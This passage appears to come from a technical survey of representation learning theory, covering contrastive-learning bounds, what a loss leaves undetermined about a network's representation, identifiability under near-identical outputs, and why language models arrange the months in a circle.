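The linear encoder did well because it couldn't carry out the shuffle. Saunshi and colleagues turn this into a theorem for encoders of the form $f(x)=W^\top\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is a fixed set of features and training chooses only $W$. Let $C$ be the matrix of average products of the features over all augmented copies, and $C_{\text{avg}}$ the same matrix after averaging the features over the copies of each input. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\le\lambda_2\le\dots$ of $I-C^{-1/2}C_{\text{avg}}C^{-1/2}$ measure how much of the variation in each direction comes from augmentation. A direction that augmentation never changes has the eigenvalue 0. For the spectral contrastive loss and any $d'\le d$, the error of the best linear head is at most

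$$\frac{4\,(2\Delta+\sqrt{r})}{\lambda_{d'+1}}+\frac{2d'\,\big(L_{\text{spec}}(f)-L^*_\varphi\big)}{(1-\lambda_{d'})(\lambda_{d+1}-\lambda_{d'})^2}.$$

Here $L^*_\varphi$ is the lowest loss that any encoder of this form can reach. The left term requires some way of labelling the augmented copies. $\Delta$ is how often the assigned labels disagree with the true ones, and $r$ is the mean squared error of the best linear fit from the features to the assigned labels.

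Unlike the bound of HaoChen and colleagues, this one uses eigenvalues that describe the augmentations as the features represent them, and it compares the loss with the best loss in the restricted class instead of the best overall. It reduces to the older bound if the features are rich enough to distinguish every augmented copy.

For the cube, let the features be the coordinates. The eigenvalues are 0 for the first $k$ directions and $1/4$ for the rest. If the label is the first coordinate, then $\Delta=r=0$, and setting $d'=k$ bounds the error by $32k$ times the excess loss. With $k=10$, an excess loss of 0.001 means the error is at most 32%, and the best linear encoder has zero error.

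The bound depends heavily on the choice of label. If the label is the majority vote of three coordinates, a linear fit to the true labels has $r=1/4$ and the left term is 8, and no other labelling brings that term below 1. The labels in the experiment used ten random weights, so the theorem would typically give no useful bound for them either. The theorem also covers only the spectral loss, whose minimum is negative. The losses in the table are all near 5, so they must come from another loss. The theorem explains why a linear encoder can succeed, but it doesn't guarantee the 99.5%.

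### First check: can a classifier identify the source image?

The lemma suggests a test that needs no downstream labels, which is to train a classifier to identify the photograph an augmented copy came from. If the classifier nearly always succeeds, those photographs have almost no augmented copies in common.

Saunshi and colleagues ran this check on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. For each class, they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 photographs an augmented image came from. On fresh augmentations of the same photographs, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the classes, even with the full set of SimCLR augmentations.

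This accuracy limits the eigenvalues in the bound of HaoChen and colleagues. Write $\lambda_i=1-\gamma_i$ for the graph of shared augmentations, and let $\tau$ be the lowest possible error at identifying the source. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the first $N$ of these values add up to at most $2\tau N$. At least $N-d$ of them are as large as $\lambda_{d+1}$, so

$$\lambda_{d+1}\le\frac{2\tau}{1-d/N}.$$

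For example, with $\tau=0.005$, $d=128$ and $N=5{,}000$, the eigenvalue $\lambda_{d+1}$ is at most 0.0103. Assuming that the best guess of the class from an augmented copy is wrong 1% of the time, the term $\alpha/\lambda_{d+1}$ is at least 0.97 before any constants. In the two-class derivation of the previous section, this term limits a mean squared error, and predicting one half for every copy already achieves 0.25. The networks that Saunshi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 1,024 dimensions, which lowers the term's minimum to 0.80, still far above 0.25. The term for imperfect training is also too large unless the network is trained almost perfectly, because it divides the excess loss by the square of a gap no larger than $\lambda_{d+1}$. The network's loss would have to be within about 0.0001 of the minimum, which nobody knows for a real dataset.

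The bound is vacuous if $\tau$ is small, but it may not be useful even if $\tau$ is large.

A more serious objection to this calculation is that the theorem is about the graph of all possible photographs, while the classifier has to choose among only 5,000. With millions of similar photographs, identifying the source would be harder and $\tau$ would be larger. Saunshi and colleagues rightly conclude only that practice may be closer to the disjoint case than theorists had supposed. An engineer could learn more by repeating the test with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 photographs and checking whether the error rises.

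### Second check: does the same loss give the same accuracy?

The next test does need labels. It involves training several architectures with the same augmentations, recording the contrastive loss on unseen data and the accuracy of a linear head at regular intervals, and plotting accuracy against loss. If two encoders have the same loss but their linear heads have errors of 10% and 60%, an upper bound on error that depends only on the loss and the data must be at least 60% for both.

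On CIFAR-10 with all of SimCLR's augmentations, the curves for a ResNet-18, a vision transformer (ViT) and an MLP-Mixer nearly coincide. The last two cut a picture into patches and have fewer built-in assumptions about how images are laid out. When Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping, and then flipping too, the curves moved apart. An engineer who tested only the full set might have concluded that the architecture made little difference.

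Text models differed more. The task was to sort articles from the standard AG News dataset into four topics. One encoder averaged the learned vectors of an article's words, ignoring their order. The others were a GRU, a recurrent network that reads words one at a time, and a small transformer. The averaging encoder scored about 90% with every augmentation, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss than the others. When augmentation deleted a random 30% of the words, the GRU also did well, but the transformer classified badly despite reaching a very low loss. Shuffling the remaining words helped the transformer somewhat.

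The GRU and the transformer both failed when each augmented copy was either the first or the second half of an article, and both recovered when the full article was added as a third option. Saunshi and colleagues found this particularly surprising because, by their reasoning, adding the full article can only reduce the overlap between different articles. They also ruled out the simplest explanation, that the encoders failed because they were trained on fragments and tested on whole articles, since averaging the representations of the fragments at test time gave almost the same results.

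These experiments were done in 2022 on small networks, so their rankings of architectures may not hold for current networks, though the reasoning behind the test still applies.

### Third check: can training reach a spurious solution?

The third check is to search for a bad encoder, because one may exist even if a few architectures give similar curves and training them didn't produce it.

Saunshi and colleagues first deliberately made the augmentations disjoint by replacing 16 of the 1,024 pixels in each augmented CIFAR-10 image with a hash, a code computed from the original photograph that in practice identifies it uniquely. An encoder that reads these pixels can match augmented copies of a photograph without using the rest of the image. The outcome on these photographs matched the hypercube result. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet-18, but their downstream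 accuracy was close to guessing. The ResNet-18 ignored the hash and classified well, although its loss was far from the minimum.

In another experiment they kept the ordinary augmentations, under which all three architectures had behaved alike. During training they subtracted the average representation of each class from the representations in that class, which removed most of the class information before the loss was computed. With this change and a small alteration to the architecture, a ResNet reached a low contrastive loss but had poor downstream accuracy. The result shows that SimCLR's loss and augmentations alone cannot explain its success. It is not evidence that SimCLR is likely to produce such a network, because ordinary training never uses labels to remove class information.

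Such a search also tests a more recent kind of assumption. Wang and colleagues restate a condition that HaoChen and Ma proposed in 2023, which requires every encoder in a given class to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x^+)-f(x)\rVert^2\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-\mu_{y(x)}\rVert^2.$$

Under this condition, no encoder in the function class can bring the copies of each photograph close together while leaving photographs with the same label widely scattered. If $\beta$ is large, good alignment forces the discrepancy of Wang and colleagues to be small. Finding one encoder that keeps copies close but scatters photographs with the same label puts an upper limit on $\beta$. Failing to find one proves much less, because the condition covers every setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach. This matters because weight decay changed the result for the two MLPs on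 the hypercube without changing the architecture.

### The case for overlap

The older theorems still hold when their assumptions are met. If positive pairs were independent draws from the same class, the inequality of Arora and colleagues would apply, and the shuffle would fail because one copy could have come from many inputs.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, argue that ordinary augmentations provide enough overlap without full independence. Like HaoChen and colleagues, they rely on chains of photographs linked by shared augmentations, such as crops of two different cars that show much the same tyre. If these links connect a whole class, pulling together the copies of each photograph also pulls the class together. For representations of unit length, they prove that

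$$\bar L_{\text{mean}}(f)\le\bar L_{\text{con}}(f)+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt\alpha+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

The left side is the cross-entropy of the mean classifier minus the logarithm of the number of classes. $\bar L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss minus $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of negatives. $D$ is now the radius of the most spread-out class, counted in links, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the two members of any positive pair. In this bound, $\alpha$ is the chance that the two members of a positive pair belong to different classes.

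This bound is empty unless its three added terms total less than 1, because a head that scores all classes equally has $\bar L_{\text{mean}}=0$ and $\bar L_{\text{con}}$ cannot fall below $-1$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, the last two terms total 0.42, which leaves less than 0.29 for $D\varepsilon$. If $D=2$, every positive pair must then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or more. An $\alpha$ above $1/16$ makes the bound empty for any encoder.

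Converting the loss into an error rate can also make the bound uninformative. Each misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. With ten equally common classes, unit-length vectors and no temperature, the mean classifier's cross-entropy is at least 1.38. Even for a perfect encoder, the usual conversion therefore gives a limit of about 2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A small temperature would solve this problem, but it would also magnify the added terms.

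Zhang and colleagues accept the basic objection. They construct their own encoder that aligns the copies of each photograph perfectly, scatters the photographs at random and reaches the minimum loss, yet classifies no better than chance. The disagreement is about whether real augmentations overlap. Their definition links two photographs only if some augmentation of one is identical to some augmentation of the other, and the source classifier's near-perfect score suggests that this is rare in CIFAR-10. Two tyres, for example, may look alike without matching pixel for pixel. The resemblance helps only if the encoder gives similar crops similar representations, which depends on the architecture and training as well as the augmentations. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) loosens the requirement by taking into account the smallest distance between augmented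 copies of two different images of the same class, so near matches also count.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated several bounds for a ResNet-18 that they had trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. As the number of negatives increased, the older bounds either grew sharply or stayed roughly constant, while theirs approached the contrastive loss. But they used the versions that assume independent positive pairs. SimCLR's crops violate that assumption, so the curves compare the formulas but don't establish a guarantee for this network. They propose a more practical tool for choosing among trained encoders, a label-free score based on the degree of overlap. They report that it tracks downstream performance well, and such a score can be useful for ranking even when the bound behind it is too loose to guarantee anything.

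## Working out what the loss leaves undetermined

The shuffled encoders of the previous section matched the loss of good encoders but were useless on downstream tasks. Even among encoders that work well, very different representations can have the same loss. To find out whether a loss fixes a property, we can work out which changes to the representation leave the loss unchanged, then check whether they all preserve the property.

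### A coordinate that the head ignores

Sevetlidis turns this into a criterion for networks trained on labels. Start with a class of admissible encoder-head pairs, for instance all settings of the weights in one architecture. The pairs that produce the same predictor form a fiber. A property $P$ of the encoder follows from the predictor exactly when it is constant on every fiber:

$$g\circ f=g'\circ f'\;\Longrightarrow\;P(f)=P(f').$$

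If $P$ is constant on fibers, the predictor determines $P$, which can be computed from any pair that produces that predictor. If two pairs in one fiber have different values of $P$, the predictor doesn't determine $P$. Neither does the loss, since it depends only on the predictor.

One counterexample is therefore enough, and Sevetlidis gives a recipe for making them. Take any pair and any function $q$ of the input, append $q(x)$ to the representation, and let the head ignore it:

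$$f^q(x)=(f(x),q(x)),\qquad g^q(u,v)=g(u).$$

The predictor is the same for every input, whatever $q$ is. The bird encoder that also output the background was an example. The choice of $q$ determines which property breaks:

- Minimality (the representation holds only what the task needs) fails if $q$ is anything the task doesn't need.
- Compression fails if $q$ is long or varied enough.
- Freedom from a nuisance, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, fails if $q$ is the hospital.
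- Invariance to a transformation, such as rotating a photograph, fails if $q$ is the angle of rotation.
- Equivariance, where transforming the input transforms the representation in a fixed way, fails if $q$ doesn't follow the pattern.
- Whether a probe can read a concept changes if $q$ is the concept.

Sevetlidis did this with real networks. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several visual styles, appending the style label raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the style from 66.7% to 100% without changing any class prediction. On CIFAR-10, appending a code for the applied transformation raised a probe's accuracy at recognising it from 59.5% to 79.1%. These results are mainly demonstrations, since an appended label was bound to be decodable.

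The result depends on which pairs are admissible. A fixed architecture may have no room for an extra coordinate, although a linear head usually leaves plenty. The waterbird probability of a ResNet-50 depends on only one direction in its 2,048-dimensional representation, the difference between the two class vectors. The encoder can put anything in the other 2,047 dimensions without changing the loss.

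Stricter classes leave less undetermined. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. For weights that meet certain conditions, it proves that any other generic weights computing the same function in the same architecture differ only in the order and positive scaling of the neurons. "Generic" excludes special cases such as a head weight of exactly zero, which the appended coordinate requires. However, a real head can give a neuron a weight arbitrarily close to zero. Networks without any nonlinearity are less constrained. As *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) discusses, they can compute the same function through hidden representations that differ in more than trivial ways.

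### Language models with identical outputs

A language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so its head leaves fewer directions unread. For any two tokens, the denominator of the softmax cancels in the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid s)}{p(w_0\mid s)}=f(s)^\top(\phi_w-\phi_{w_0}).$$

Suppose another model, with encoder $f'$, token vectors $\phi'_w$ and the same number of dimensions $d$, gives the same probabilities in every context. Fix $w_0$, choose $d$ other tokens, and let the differences $\phi_w-\phi_{w_0}$ be the columns of a matrix $L$. Build $L'$ from the other model in the same way. The log-ratios agree, so

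$$L^\top f(s)=L'^\top f'(s).$$

If the chosen differences point in $d$ independent directions, $L$ has an inverse, and

$$f(s)=A f'(s),\qquad A=L^{-\top}L'^\top.$$

The same matrix $A$ works for every context. The diversity condition requires both the representations $f(s)$ and the token differences to span all $d$ dimensions. The requirement on the representations makes $A$ invertible, because a singular $A$ would confine them to fewer dimensions. The head changes to compensate, with $\phi_w-\phi_{w_0}=A^{-\top}(\phi'_w-\phi'_{w_0})$.

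Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) proved this linear identifiability for a broad family of models, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) combines that proof with later versions. The two models may have completely different architectures, but the theorem covers only the last representation before the softmax.

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions, so Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet. Image classifiers often don't meet it. Even with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 has at most 999 independent differences for its 2,048 dimensions. When the condition fails, the same argument determines only the part of the representation that affects the class probabilities.

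The map preserves linear decodability. If a probe $B$ works on $f$, then $BA$ gets identical scores on $f'$, because $Bf(s)=(BA)f'(s)$. The map also preserves equal differences, so two pairs of contexts that share a difference vector in one model also share one in the other.

Angles, distances and single neurons don't survive. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose $f'$ assigns two contexts the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Under $f$ they become $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$. The angle between them drops from 90° to about 18°, and the distance rises from 1.41 to 2.24. The first neuron of $f$ is the first neuron of $f'$ plus three times its second, so it responds to both contexts. Claims about cosine similarity, nearest neighbours or "the neuron for French" therefore don't follow from the outputs. Nor does the accuracy of a probe fitted to a small sample with a penalty on large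 weights, because $B$ and $BA$ can differ greatly in size.

Other losses leave smaller ambiguities. If two encoders of the same dimension give the same inner product $f(x)^\top f(x')$ for every pair of inputs, as with the spectral contrastive loss, they differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the angles and distances between representations are fixed.

| Change to the representation | Best linear probe | Angles and distances | Single neurons |
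|---|---|---|---|
| Adding coordinates the head ignores | can improve | can change | new ones appear |
| Invertible linear map | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Rotation or reflection | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Reordering neurons, flipping signs | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged up to order and sign |

### Nearly identical outputs

Two separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so an engineer needs to know what happens when the probabilities are merely close. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

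$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p')=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

which equals the extra cross-entropy that $p'$ incurs on data drawn from $p$. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can be as small as one likes without any linear map relating the representations.

A two-dimensional example with four classes shows why. The class vectors have length $\rho$, with cat pointing right, dog up, truck left and ship down. Each image has a representation of length 1 that points in the same direction as its class vector. A permuted model swaps the truck and ship vectors and moves the representations of truck and ship images with them. Every representation still points in the direction of its own class vector, so both models make the same predictions. But no linear map can turn the first model's representations into the second's, because a linear map that leaves the cat and dog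 representations in place leaves the whole plane in place, and the truck representations have moved from left to down.

For a truck image, both models give truck a score of $\rho$, two other classes a score of 0 and the opposite class a score of $-\rho$. They differ only in whether cat or dog is the opposite class. The KL divergence is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}},$$

which is 0.033 for $\rho=5$ and about 0.0005 for $\rho=10$. As $\rho$ grows, the models differ more and more in their log-probabilities for cat and dog, but both probabilities shrink so fast that the difference hardly counts. The representations don't change at all.

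Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs. They measured linear similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates the representations and 0 if they have no linear relation. The four-class swap scores 0.5, and their simulated pairs scored lower. The table also lists their log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance, a stricter alternative to KL.

| Length $\rho$ | KL divergence | LLV distance | Mean canonical correlation |
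|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

If every input has only one correct label, the training loss of both models also tends to zero. Two networks can therefore reach near-zero loss and still have representations that no linear map connects. Language models seem prone to this problem, because in most contexts all but a few tokens have tiny probabilities.

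The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one training run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.13, which is not small. The pair therefore shows that networks with nearly the same loss can arrange their classes differently, but not that networks with nearly the same outputs can.

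The LLV distance compares log-probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. It rescales each label's log-probabilities by a measure of their spread and measures how much the gap between the models varies from input to input. It does the same across labels for each input, then takes the largest value. A small extra term makes it a proper distance. In $d$ dimensions, if the LLV distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then a dissimilarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1 is at most $2d\varepsilon$. This bound is informative only if $\varepsilon<1/(2d)$, which is 0.25 in two dimensions and 0.0005 in a thousand. The CIFAR-10 pair had an LLV distance of about 1.55, far too large for the bound to be informative.

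A later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits (the scores that go into the softmax, shifted to average zero). A small logit distance guarantees that the representations are close to linearly related, provided the logits vary enough in every direction of the representation. The paper also works out how far KL can stand in for it. If neither model ever gives a label a probability below $p_{\min}$, with $p_{\min}<1/3$, then

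$$2\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;d_{\text{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\log p_{\min})^2}{p_{\min}}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $p_{\min}$ is at most $1/50{,}000$, so the factor on the right is at least 23 million. For a KL divergence of 0.01, the upper bound on the squared logit distance is then at least 234,000. The authors conclude that the bound does not usefully limit this distance in practice.

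This affects distillation, in which engineers train a student network to copy a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising KL. Nielsen and colleagues found that such students could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to minimise the logit distance instead kept more of these concepts. So linear decodability, which survives when the outputs are identical, can disappear when they are only close in KL, and a probe developed on a large model may fail on its distilled copy.

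### Consistent representations and correct ones

Suppose every training run did give the same representation. It could still be the wrong one for the purpose at hand. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate the two ideas. A representation is statistically identifiable if all networks that minimise the loss agree on it, up to a stated group of simple transformations such as rotations. It is structurally identifiable if all of them recover the actual variables $u$ that generated the data, again up to such a group. Both definitions allow an error $\varepsilon$ (near-identifiability):

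$$\lVert f-h\circ f'\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(statistical)},\qquad \lVert h\circ f-u\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(structural)},$$

where $h$ is a member of the group. If every bird network learned the same two mixtures of size and colour, its representation would be statistically identifiable up to reordering. It wouldn't be structurally identifiable up to reordering, because no neuron would stand for size alone.

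Structural identifiability is much harder to get without labels. Disentanglement is the special case in which the true variables are independent and each should have its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that disentanglement is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the models and the data. For example, suppose size and colour are independent standard normal variables that generate the images. If we rotate the pair by 45°, each new coordinate mixes size and colour, but the new coordinates are also independent standard normal variables. A generator that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images from them, so we can't determine which pair is the true one from the images, however many we have.

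Training with labels can reduce what the loss leaves undetermined. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, with enough capacity and under assumptions about how the data arise, the best classifier recovers the variables relevant to the classes up to a linear mixture. Aligning single neurons with single variables requires further conditions.

Nelson and colleagues also extend statistical identifiability to inner layers, which the softmax theorem doesn't reach. Let $f$ be the network up to the layer in question and $g$ the rest, and suppose training fixes the final outputs $g\circ f$. If $g$ preserves distances exactly, two inputs are as far apart in the inner layer as they are in the output. Two networks with the same outputs then have the same distances in their inner layers, so the layers differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. If $g$ can stretch or shrink distances locally by a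 factor of up to $1+L$, the same holds with an error of

$$\varepsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model. The error falls slowly as the distortion shrinks. The square root is about 0.46 for a distortion of 10% and still 0.14 for 1%.

This theorem doesn't contradict the example of the appended coordinate, because that example fails the distance condition. A head that ignores a coordinate sends different representations to the same output, so no finite factor limits its distortion. The condition is more plausible for an autoencoder, which has to rebuild the whole input, than for a classifier. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is hard to test, but they controlled it in small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where pairs with less distortion did have more similar representations.

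Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. First, whitening transforms the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces an unknown linear map to an unknown rotation. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. If it succeeds, only the order and signs of the coordinates remain undetermined. It fails for Gaussian variables because, after whitening, every rotation of them is equally independent.

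In trained models, ICA resolves part of the ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues compared independently trained copies of the same model and measured the average error as a share of the diameter of the representation space. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 0.219 with the best reordering of neurons, 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA, which didn't use the pairing between the two models' representations, reached 0.202, a quarter of the best rotation's improvement over reordering. The corresponding share was 40% for a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers and 59% for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. For the language models, even the best linear map left 60% of the error that reordering left, though Nelson and colleagues call this linear alignment excellent.

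The masked autoencoders fit the theory better, but not perfectly. Their error was 0.109 with the best rotation and 0.036 with the best linear map, so the two representations differed by some stretching as well as a rotation.

For structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the true variables are independent and not Gaussian, that the process turning them into data roughly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. An ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA then nearly recovers the true variables up to order and sign. They tested this on four image datasets with known variables, scoring how far each coordinate encodes only one variable. Adding ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE, a specialised method. They used the known variables to help choose each model's settings, so these scores are a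 best case.

In a cell-microscopy experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees on the representations of a large masked autoencoder to detect whether a particular gene was disabled, and tested them on plates of cells not used in training. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC (the chance that the classifier ranks an altered cell image above a normal one) was 0.690 after whitening, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. ICA gave the best result for all six genes. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they are sensitive to a rotation that wouldn't affect the best linear probe.

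### What the task requires and what the encoder keeps

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) uses the loss to determine which information a good representation has to contain, a question the fiber criterion leaves open. A best output for an input is one with the lowest expected loss. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if some head can compute a best output from it for each input. When each input has only one best output, a Bayes-sufficient representation is minimal if it contains no information beyond that output.

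The information an encoder must keep depends on the loss. Suppose two photographs show a waterbird with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. If only the error rate matters, the best answer is "waterbird" for both, so the encoder may give them the same representation. Under cross-entropy, the best answer is the probability itself, so the encoder must give the photographs different representations. Under squared error, the representation must determine the expected value of the label. Under next-token cross-entropy, it must determine the probability of every token, including those that almost never occur.

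Sevetlidis tested what networks keep beyond this minimum. In a synthetic task, a sign $S$ determines the more likely class and a level $T$ from 1 to 5 determines how likely it is. Classification needs only $S$, but predicting the probability needs both. By exact calculation, a representation with $S$ alone has the same error rate as one with both $S$ and $T$, but a higher cross-entropy (0.5623 versus 0.5038). He then trained encoders on noisy inputs with each objective, using a narrow or a wide representation, and fitted probes over 30 random seeds. Guessing $T$ gives 20% accuracy.

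| Encoder | Probe accuracy for $S$ | Probe accuracy for $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the class, narrow | 100% | 20.0% |
| Trained on the class, wide | 100% | 31.3% |
| Trained on the probability, narrow | 99.9% | 27.6% |
| Trained on the probability, wide | 100% | 47.6% |
| Random weights, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% |

The narrow classifier discarded the level completely, while the wide one kept some of it, although classification didn't require it. $T$ was slightly more decodable from an untrained encoder with random weights (bottom row) than from the wide classifier, so training probably left some of the input's information about the level in place rather than building a representation of it.

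The pattern also holds for photographs. Sevetlidis started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, covering 277 species in 40 biological families. Before further training, a probe identified the species with 46.2% accuracy. After training on families alone, accuracy was 42.9% with 512 dimensions and 31.5% with 64. After training on species, it was 54.2% and 51.5%. Since 64 dimensions were enough to hold species information when the encoder was trained on species, a lack of space alone doesn't explain the 31.5%. Much of the species information in the family encoders was probably left over from pretraining, since the pretrained network was already at 46.2%.

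An engineer who finds an attribute in a classifier's representation therefore can't conclude that the task required it. A narrower representation may remove some of the unneeded information, as it did for the background in Waterbirds, but the 31.5% is still about ninety times chance.

### Training does not choose at random

One objection to all these theorems is that training starts from particular weights and follows a particular algorithm, so nobody should expect it to append a useless label or permute the classes at random. If training reliably reaches one kind of solution, it may not matter that others exist.

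The objection is right about training, but the theorems concern what the loss implies, not what is likely. Sevetlidis explicitly allows for a fixed rule that picks one encoder-head pair for each predictor, in which case the predictor and the rule together determine every property of the encoder. An argument that relies on such a rule needs evidence about it.

Some of that evidence suggests that separately trained networks learn similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in the plane, using widths from 16 to 256 neurons and twenty random seeds per width, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks had smaller and less variable LLV distances, and their representations were more alike. Roeder, Metz and Kingma also observed that representations come closer to linear equivalence as models and datasets grow. But the two CIFAR-10 networks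 arranged their classes differently even though they differed only in their training run. Training settings also affect representations, as weight decay did on the hypercube.

Showing that training usually produces a certain representation therefore requires repeated runs, and the result covers only the architectures, data and training settings used in those runs. An inspector who receives a finished model often doesn't know how it was trained. In that case, the inspector can infer from the model's outputs only the properties shared by every admissible encoder with those outputs, and has to measure the representation itself to learn anything else about it.

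## Predicting the geometry from the objective and the data

Two language models can produce exactly the same outputs and still differ in the angles and distances between their representations. With additional facts about the training data, or about the path that training takes, researchers can predict a definite shape for the representations and then look for it in trained networks.

### Why the months form a circle

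Language models tend to arrange the twelve months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embedding models, which give each word a single vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur in the same stretch of text, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word $i$. If the rows of $W$ are the word vectors, training approximately minimises

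$$\lVert WW^\top-M\rVert^2,\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The ideal inner product of two word vectors is roughly the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than they would by chance. The ideal scores under InfoNCE depend on the same kind of ratio.

Suppose that $M_{ij}$ for two months depends only on the interval $d$ between them, so that $M_{ij}=C(d)$. December is next to January, so $d$ runs from 0 to 6. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the row above shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Number the months $j=0,\dots,11$. The months $d$ ahead of month $i$ and $d$ behind it have the same entry, and $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)=2\cos a\cos b$, so

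$$\sum_j M_{ij}\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}=\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12},\qquad \lambda_k=C(0)+2\sum_{d=1}^{5}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}+(-1)^kC(6).$$

Sines satisfy the same equation. The eigenvectors are therefore waves that complete $k$ cycles a year, and the best word vectors use them as coordinates, each scaled by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$.

For example, let co-occurrence halve with each month of separation, so $C(d)=2^{-d}$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_6$ are 2.95, 1.98, 0.98, 0.61, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.33. The first belongs to a constant wave, which doesn't distinguish the months. The second belongs to a sine and a cosine, which put month $j$ at

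$$\sqrt{1.98/6}\,\big(\cos 30^\circ j,\ \sin 30^\circ j\big).$$

The first pair of waves forms a circle of radius 0.57 with the months in calendar order, and it accounts for 44% of the variance between months. The next pair goes round twice a year with radius 0.41. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows only the circle, and adding the third direction bends it into a saddle.

The calendar order of the months depends on co-occurrence in the text decreasing as the interval between months grows, as well as on symmetry. Symmetry alone is not enough, because if co-occurrence repeated every six months, $\lambda_1$ would be zero and January and July would have the same vector.

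The geometry also depends on training. The standard method, word2vec, learns two vectors for each word and fits $M$ with $WW'^\top$. As with a softmax head, this determines $W$ only up to an invertible linear map, so a thin ellipse can have the same loss as a circle. Karkada and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that $W'$ starts as a rotated copy of $W$, a relation that gradient training then preserves closely enough to fix the shape.

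### The circle in real text and in a language model

Karkada and colleagues measured $M$ for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and found the circle. They computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of $M$, so the result tests the symmetry of the text, not the account of training. The years 1700 to 2020 formed an open, rippled curve, as a similar theorem predicts for a line of dates. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, which get so much coverage that the symmetry breaks. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes. It assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the measured eigenvalues are negative.

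The theory doesn't cover large language models, but the months also formed a circle in the activations of a small one, Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers had to leave out May when finding the main directions of the word embeddings, because it is also a verb. They could include it for Gemma, which could use the context. Other features of Gemma's geometry came from the way it splits text into tokens. It splits numbers into single digits, so 1735 and 1835 had similar representations. For the US states, the largest direction separated one-token names from two-token names, and the researchers removed it before comparing the remaining directions with the map.

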